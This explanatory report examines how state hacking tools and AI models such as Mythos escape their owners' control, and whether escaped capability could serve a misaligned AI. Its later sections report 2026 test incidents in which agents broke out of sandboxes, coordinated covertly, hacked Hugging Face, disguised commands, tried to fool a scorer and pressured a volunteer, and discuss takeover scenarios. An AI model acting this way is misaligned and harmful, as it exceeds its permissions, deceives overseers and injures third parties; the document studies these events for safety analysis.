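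An agency that depends on a company's model can lose access because of a dispute that has little to do with the agency, whereas nobody could have switched off the NSA's copy of EternalBlue. If the agency runs its own copy of the model, thieves have another place to steal it from. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported that the NSA had permission to use Mythos on classified networks. Those networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a copy of the model presumably has to run inside them.

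### The test on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command.

An unnamed official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test the model on their own systems, and that it had found certain flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them that fast. The NSA declined to comment. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes Joshi, an Economist writer who had helped spread Warner's remark. He said that taking the remark literally would be a mistake, because the result surely depended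 on other tools and "very particular conditions".

Warner was repeating a conversation and arguing for compulsory testing of new models, so the official's version is safer to rely on. Even that version matters for containment, because agencies store their secret tools on classified networks, and the CIA's task force found one such network badly defended in 2017. If a model can find ways into those networks within hours, a rival state with a similar model may be able to steal the tools more easily.

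### Other states

Much less is public about other governments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used an earlier Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers broke the work into small tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself and that only a few of the attacks succeeded.

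Anthropic could see this because the hackers used its service, which keeps records. A state that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such records with anyone else. The public evidence therefore probably overstates how much foreign agencies rely on American models.

### Outsiders on the first day

Anthropic had planned to release Mythos Preview to a limited number of organisations. A few people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used it regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly got in through a contractor and did not use the model for hacking.

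This is the shortest containment time of any case since Stuxnet, if the count starts at the announcement. Anthropic's researchers had been testing Mythos for about a month by then, so counting from the start of testing still gives only weeks. The NSA probably kept control of EternalBlue for at least a year. Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, so even if Anthropic hadn't noticed before then, the detection lag was at most two weeks, far shorter than the CIA's 321 days.

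The outsiders relied on access that came with a job, as Peter Williams did when he took Trenchant's exploits. The consequences seem to have been much milder this time because the outsiders used a model on someone else's computers, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that they copied it.

### Four kinds of loss

Whether the owner of an AI model can recover from a loss depends on what got out.

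| What the outsider gets | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|
| Access to a model on the owner's computers | Close the account, which stops further use |
| A copy of the model weights | Nothing that would take the copy back |
| Enough of the model's answers to train a rival | Block further collection, but the rival keeps what it has learned |
| Exploits the model has already written | Tell the software's makers, then wait for people to install the patches |

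Closing an account is quick, but it doesn't retrieve what the user has saved. Someone with two weeks of access to Mythos could have kept exploits that would work until software makers patched the flaws.

Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the company's permission, retrain it to comply with dangerous requests, and avoid any filters the company applies on its own computers. Unlike a stolen exploit, which loses value as people patch the flaw it uses, a stolen model can keep finding new flaws, although newer models will gradually overtake it. An agency can split a stockpile of exploits among separate vaults, but a model is useful only whole, and the agency must guard each extra copy.

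In distillation, a rival developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can do this without a break-in, using an ordinary paying account, and the requests can look like normal business. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but the original's owner can't patch it or switch it off because it is a separate model on someone else's machines.

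The exploits bring back the old problem of a stockpile that can be stolen, now on a larger scale. By April 2026 Anthropic held details of thousands of serious unpatched flaws, whereas Jason Healey had estimated in 2016 that the NSA held a few dozen zero-days. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the NSA would keep only flaws that suited its operations, and Anthropic was reporting its flaws to get them fixed. But reporting was slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* says Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had led to a CVE, a numbered public record of a flaw. Many of the rest may have been minor or false, and some software makers fix flaws without publishing a record, but a thief would still have found many flaws worth stealing.

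### How well laboratories guard the weights

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) contains the most widely used scale for how well a laboratory protects its model weights. It defines five security levels according to which attackers the laboratory could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers a laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
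| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Laboratories have mostly promised protection in the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers from stealing the weights. The standard is around SL3, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for models that give substantial help with serious cyberattacks.

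The laboratories wrote these descriptions themselves, before Mythos. The descriptions also leave a gap in protection against skilled insiders, where the record of leaks is worst. Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams were such insiders, and they stole from agencies and contractors that had secret clearances, isolated networks and decades of practice. A model that states want as a weapon is an obvious target for a top-priority operation, so SL5 is the relevant security level.

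### How soon others caught up

Guarding a model matters less once other people have one that is nearly as good. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. In June more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some signatories wanted the export order lifted because they used the models, but Epoch AI's evidence also suggests that the models are not uniquely good at finding flaws.

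Open-weight models took a little longer. By the end of June, less than three months after the announcement, Nextgov/FCW reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of the big American laboratories' models. In October, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested how well AI agents could spot vulnerabilities in proposed changes to software. GLM 5.3, from a Chinese developer that has usually published its models' weights, was in the leading group with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6. Each found about three in four of the vulnerabilities, and the differences among them were not significant.

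These results mostly concern finding flaws. Mythos's lead was largest in exploiting them, and open models may have needed longer to match that. Still, restricting access to Mythos seems to have given defenders extra months rather than years, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### If rediscovery became ten times as common

When many people have models that search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find a flaw that is being kept secret. RAND estimated that outsiders make public about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile in a typical year. If the yearly chance is p, the share still secret after t years is (1 − p)^t, and half are public when t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). At 5.7 percent, that takes 11.8 years. If AI raised the chance tenfold to 57 percent, it would take about ten months.

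| Flaws still secret, out of 100 | At 5.7% a year | At 57% a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 94 | 43 |
| After three years | 84 | 8 |
| After five years | 75 | 1 or 2 |

The tenfold rise is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much AI has changed the rate for a real stockpile. The starting rate is also doubtful, because BUSBY's flaws became public faster than a steady 5.7 percent a year would imply. The calculation still shows how quickly a stockpile would come to need constant replacement.

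### How often AI systems find the same flaws

Several groups have directly measured how much the flaws found by different AI systems overlap. AISLE, a security company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that its own system had already discovered. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) counted a success only when a model identified the same piece of code, cause, method of attack and effect. With four tries at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. Three of the cheaper models together found 70 for $66.

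The models had a large advantage, though, because the researchers told them which files to look in, and a real searcher would have to work that out. The company also benefits if people believe that cheap models plus a good system can do this work. The overlap was much lower in the kind of software that states most want to break into. A typical model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31 percent of those in C, the language behind much of the world's operating systems and network software.

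A smaller test on Mythos's own discoveries gave a less impressive result. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files and three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time and never found the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. A Claude model succeeded once, and Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, never did. The last two results are weak evidence of what models could do in 2026, because both models appear to be from 2025. The paper calls its Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to a version from May 2025, and its version of Kimi K2 dates from that July.

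Reports from software maintainers suggest that the overlap also occurs outside tests. On a security mailing list in April, the Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, signing as greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang, a Red Hat engineer, described duplicate reports arriving while flaws were supposed to be secret. Another contributor to the thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), had seen little evidence of duplicates after reporting a dozen or so flaws to one large project. That is a small sample, but the maintainers gave no counts.

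AI systems also tend to miss the same flaws. In the October test, the three leading agents together found about nine in ten of the planted targets. All eight agents combined found only one more target than the top four and missed 23, far more than they would have if their failures had been independent. In AISLE's test, when the models had extra background on the code, 21 of the 95 flaws were found by every model and 11 by none.

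So a single rate for the whole stockpile is misleading. An agency would quickly lose the flaws that any good model can find, but might keep the others for years. It could use a model to sort its collection and report the flaws the model finds easily. The harder ones would become more valuable, at least until a better model found many of them at once.

The duplicate reports that kernel developers received suggest that searchers using similar models tend to find the same flaws. One argument for stockpiling assumes that flaws are so plentiful that separate searchers would rarely find the same ones. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, from HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, suggests that flaws may be that plentiful. Even then, searchers using similar models could still overlap, because they don't choose at random.

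### More flaws than people can patch

Rediscovery helps the public only if the second finder reports the flaw and people install the patch. The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). In October, 17,049 were published, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

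The number of flaws that defenders consider urgent has risen much less than the total number. The records don't show which flaws AI found, but researchers at the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws traced to AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same share as for other flaws. Only one confirmed attack involved a flaw published through Project Glasswing.

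Attackers are getting faster, however. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports from the same study that the median time from publishing a flaw to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Of the flaws that attackers did use, about 23 percent were attacked on or before the day they were published. AI may be part of the reason. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and Mythos's results on known Linux flaws suggest that a model can then do much of the work of building an attack.

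Installing patches quickly has its own risks. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's services, American air traffic control, several banks and the NSA's internal classified network within about a week. *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, telling Congress that the failures were separate and linked to "maintenance and technical changes". Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in a July update. According to Clayton's account in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's outage came from efforts to patch PHP, software that runs many websites. If patching can take down the NSA's own network, a hospital with old scanners and a small IT staff has good reason to be cautious.

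This weakens an agency's case for keeping a flaw secret when models can easily find it, because someone else will probably have it soon and the agency can replace it more easily than before. Reporting the flaw is still better for the public, but it now adds to a longer queue of patches and gives attackers a clue they can use sooner. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch, and many didn't do so in time.

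## Whether escaped offensive capability could serve a misaligned AI system

As far as anyone knows, people were behind every use of an escaped state hacking tool. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, could become another kind of user. The argument that this is a real danger has four parts:

1. States will build arsenals that AI systems write or operate.
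2. Some of these arsenals will get away from their owners while they are still dangerous.
3. A misaligned AI system could end up with one, because it steals the arsenal, because a state puts it in charge of the arsenal, or because it is itself the weapon.
4. The arsenal would let it do more harm than it could do otherwise.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8^4, or about 41 percent.

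### Who has argued this

Versions of the argument predate the models that could make it come true. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that competition would make it hard for states not to build AI weapons, and that stealing a powerful AI system might be as simple as copying and pasting it. *The AI risk repository* (2024) catalogues risks, including AI systems that hack into military hardware and take over its weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, counts misaligned systems among the possible users of dangerous abilities such as hacking. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that defence planners prepare for human enemies and not for software that acts for itself.

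Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give the fullest account of how escaped offensive capability could serve a misaligned AI system. They describe AI agents that plan and carry out hacking operations without human help. They think states will want such agents because threatening another country's power, fuel and water is a strong way to coerce it. An agent that could retaliate even after an attack had cut off its own government would also deter attackers, which might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using these agents before fully testing them. If the operators lost control of one, it could copy itself across many networks, and nobody could be sure they had removed every copy.

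They cite the Shadow Brokers leaks as evidence that leaked tools spread fast, and note that somebody could rebuild an agent from its model weights alone. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI system far more intelligent than people, which makes it easier to test than most earlier versions. When they wrote, however, there was no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous agent, and they admitted that a reliable system for directing a whole operation was only a technical possibility.

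### Whether states will build such arsenals

AI-written arsenals are almost certain, since models can already produce working exploits and the NSA reportedly uses one of the best of these models. AI-operated arsenals are less advanced, but attackers have started using AI in their operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how hackers used Claude in a month-long attack on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. It also describes a 2026 attack on Taiwan in which AI agents reportedly did everything from scouting government systems to taking the data.

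In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies that could bring their AI models onto classified systems. In August a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which private companies will hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. According to Just Security, the memorandum does not rule out AI agents. The thefts from Trenchant are a reason to worry about bringing in more companies.

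Smaller states are likely to follow, as *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) predicts. A treaty might slow them, but Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. Hacking tools are cheap and easy to deny owning, and exploits would become useless if a state showed them to inspectors.

### How often arsenals escape

The NSA, the CIA and Trenchant all lost hacking tools that still worked, so a rich and careful owner can lose an arsenal before it becomes obsolete. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, because the record leaves out stockpiles that stayed secret and thefts that no one noticed.

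The missing cases pull the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that the public knows of five thefts over ten years.

| Stockpiles in existence | Share of thefts that become known | Yearly risk for each stockpile | Chance of a theft within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0.5% | 5% |
| 20 | All | 2.5% | 22% |
| 20 | One in four | 10% | 65% |

The five thefts are consistent with both a risk that most governments would accept and one that few would. Nobody outside the agencies knows which row is closest to the true risk. The CIA didn't notice its own loss, which suggests that the agencies may not know either.

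Known containment times probably understate how long tools stay contained, since they leave out every tool that hasn't escaped yet. The survival analysis that RAND's researchers used for secret flaws wouldn't fully work here, because some tools that seem secure may already be in a rival's hands.

So the second part of the argument holds if it means that some arsenals will escape, but it's unproven that most will. Early experience with AI models isn't encouraging, since outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos Preview quickly.

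### The tests that went wrong

The best evidence about misaligned systems comes from tests in 2026. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve hidden text from practice targets, usually on an isolated set of computers. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real people and organisations during such tests. In all these cases, the testers had relaxed the safeguards used in public versions of the models, and the models were pursuing their assigned tasks.

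OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's timeline. On 12 May, during training, an AI agent left a note for other agents on an internal system that OpenAI had not intended for messages. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what was happening. The agents' activity crashed the system on 4 July. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

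On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI found them through a security alert on 19 July.

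OpenAI took 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to discover the wider problem, and eight days from the Hugging Face break-in. Accounts differ on how it found out, but in both of them Hugging Face noticed first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that an OpenAI engineer told a conference that staff learned of the July breakout from Hugging Face's announcement, whereas OpenAI wrote that it learned from its own alert.

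The scale of the attack surprised even the investigators. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to study the agents' behaviour. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had formed teams, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

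They were trying to cheat. Most already had the flag, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the agents' last six days inside OpenAI's network therefore comes mostly from the company.

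### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

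In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

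The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it could reach had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, since its models had described the systems they attacked as simulated. In a later assessment, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. They also reran the research model that had originally stopped by itself, and it continued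 the attack in most of the reruns.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They exploited flaws that OpenAI didn't know about | Testers had left the connection open by mistake |
| Agents involved | About 1,200 in contact with one another | One at a time, in seven test runs |
| Aim | To cheat on the test | To find the flag |
| Who noticed first | The victim | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
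| Longest delay | 54 days | About seven months |
| Concealment | Agents disguised some commands in about 7% of the records that outside investigators studied | None found |

OpenAI's case was more serious, but the table compares two sets of incidents and doesn't rank the companies' models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, much as Claude had. Meta had a similar case there.

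### Accident or misalignment

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes a security executive who blamed the incidents on "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". He was right that better sandboxes would have prevented most of the damage, but the mistakes don't explain why the models attacked strangers once they could reach them.

AISI's tests help separate the two questions, because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had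 accidentally made some exercises look impossible, which probably encouraged the models to try other methods, but some models misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

Whether this counts as misalignment depends partly on what one means by a goal. The testers wanted the models to solve the exercise, and the models were trying to solve it or appear to have solved it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found no sign of a broader goal. OpenAI's account, published later, describes something closer to one. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, but the behavior still arose from an assigned test. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out of its computers, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

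These incidents may not be representative either, because they became public through a few organisations that searched their records and published what they found. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it doesn't show what companies that haven't looked would find. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

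### Thief, operator or weapon

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can steal from an organisation that employs skilled defenders. They took test data and passwords. An intelligence agency's network would be a harder target, but an AI company's list of unpatched flaws might not be. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it must now guard against its own models hacking their way out as well as people stealing the weights.

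A misaligned system wouldn't need to steal hacking tools if a state had already given them to it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that war makes this more likely, because commanders under pressure value speed and may give AI systems sensitive data and more independence than they otherwise would. This is a hypothesis that the paper hasn't tested on real decisions, but it's easy to believe that a government losing a war would act this way.

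The relaxed safeguards also matter more here than for ordinary users. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. An agency that wants a model to attack things can't use a version that refuses to. Even defenders have this problem. Claude models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. A state would probably switch off the same filters that the testers did, but it could keep the monitoring. OpenAI says its own monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

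This makes the operator route the most likely of the three. It requires no theft, and several governments have reasons to take it.

If the AI system is itself the weapon, as Dubber and Lazar imagine, then losing control of the system also means losing the arsenal. The main obstacle is hardware. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that agents on hijacked machines might not have the computing power a large model needs to perform well. OpenAI's agents never faced this difficulty because they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Dubber and Lazar accept that spreading a model over many distant machines would make it slow, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. Nobody has yet shown a leading model running that way in secret.

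### What an arsenal would add

An AI system capable of stealing an arsenal of hacking tools might also be able to build its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws themselves, without needing those the NSA had found. If models keep improving, stolen exploits will become less useful to them.

A misaligned AI system that can write its own exploits may have little use for leaked ones, but an agency's arsenal also includes implants already inside foreign networks, stolen passwords and notes on how particular targets work. The agency may have spent years getting these, and skill at writing code isn't a quick substitute. Ready-made tools would also help a weaker system, such as an older open-weight model, just as EternalBlue helped WannaCry's makers.

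The objection holds for a very capable system, because stolen exploits would add little to what it could do on its own. The danger would then come from the system's own abilities, and guarding the state's stockpile would barely reduce it.

Cotra is more worried about that kind of danger. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. They could then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring, and might eventually control systems that armies depend on. She describes the Hugging Face attack as more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure such a distance. A reader replied that the agents might only have been trying very hard to finish a task, which fits most of what they did, but Cotra argues that the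 next group might try equally hard to stay hidden.

### Objections from the earlier leaks

One view is that software alone is not a threat, because every known user of the leaked tools was an organised human group with money, servers and a purpose. Even WannaCry's makers seem to have relied on a security company's version of EternalBlue.

The Hugging Face attack weakens that objection. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to IST, and no person directed the agents. Some agents looked for flaws, while others looked for passwords or coordinated the work. They weren't very well organised and sometimes blocked one another. One agent doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead because another agent had told it to. A group like that can carry out a break-in, but it is unknown whether it could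 keep up a campaign for months, as the Lazarus Group has, and pay for its own computers.

Leaks also help defenders. After the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published their material, software makers could fix the flaws and security companies could recognise the tools. OpenAI likewise told a software maker about a flaw its agents had used. But an AI system that quietly took an arsenal would have no reason to publish it. A closer comparison is the Chinese group APT31, which used a copied NSA exploit for about 28 months before Microsoft patched the flaw.

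The most practical objection is that people can turn an AI system off. Anthropic did this to two of its models under the US government's order of June 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) took the shutdown as a sign of how abruptly a state can change access to such systems. AISI stopped all its tests within an hour of its security alert. The NSA and the CIA had no similar way to turn off their hacking tools once they had leaked.

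An off switch works only if someone knows when to use it and the model is running where they can reach it. OpenAI could have turned its model off at any point in the 54 days. Open-weight models have no central switch, and Alex Stamos, a security executive, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that many hacking groups would have this level of ability "in a matter of months". A state that runs its own copy of a model on a classified network could turn it off, but outsiders could not check that it had.

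### What carries over from 2017

Slow patching would make escaped AI-built tools dangerous in almost the same way it did leaked state tools, and an AI system could exploit it as WannaCry did. Bystanders who run the same software as the intended targets are also still at risk.

Outside partners remain a weak point. Peter Williams stole from a contractor, and the testing mistakes that exposed outside companies to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all involved Irregular.

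Anyone with an ordinary computer could run EternalBlue, but a stolen copy of a leading model needs powerful, expensive machines that somebody has to own or hijack. This new requirement helps defenders.

AI agents may be harder to stop than WannaCry, which Marcus Hutchins could stop by registering one web domain because every copy contained the same few lines of code. An AI agent that met such an obstacle could try something else. Copies of one model might still share a weakness, as OpenAI's agents did when they trusted instructions from strangers, but defenders would have to find it while the agents were adapting.
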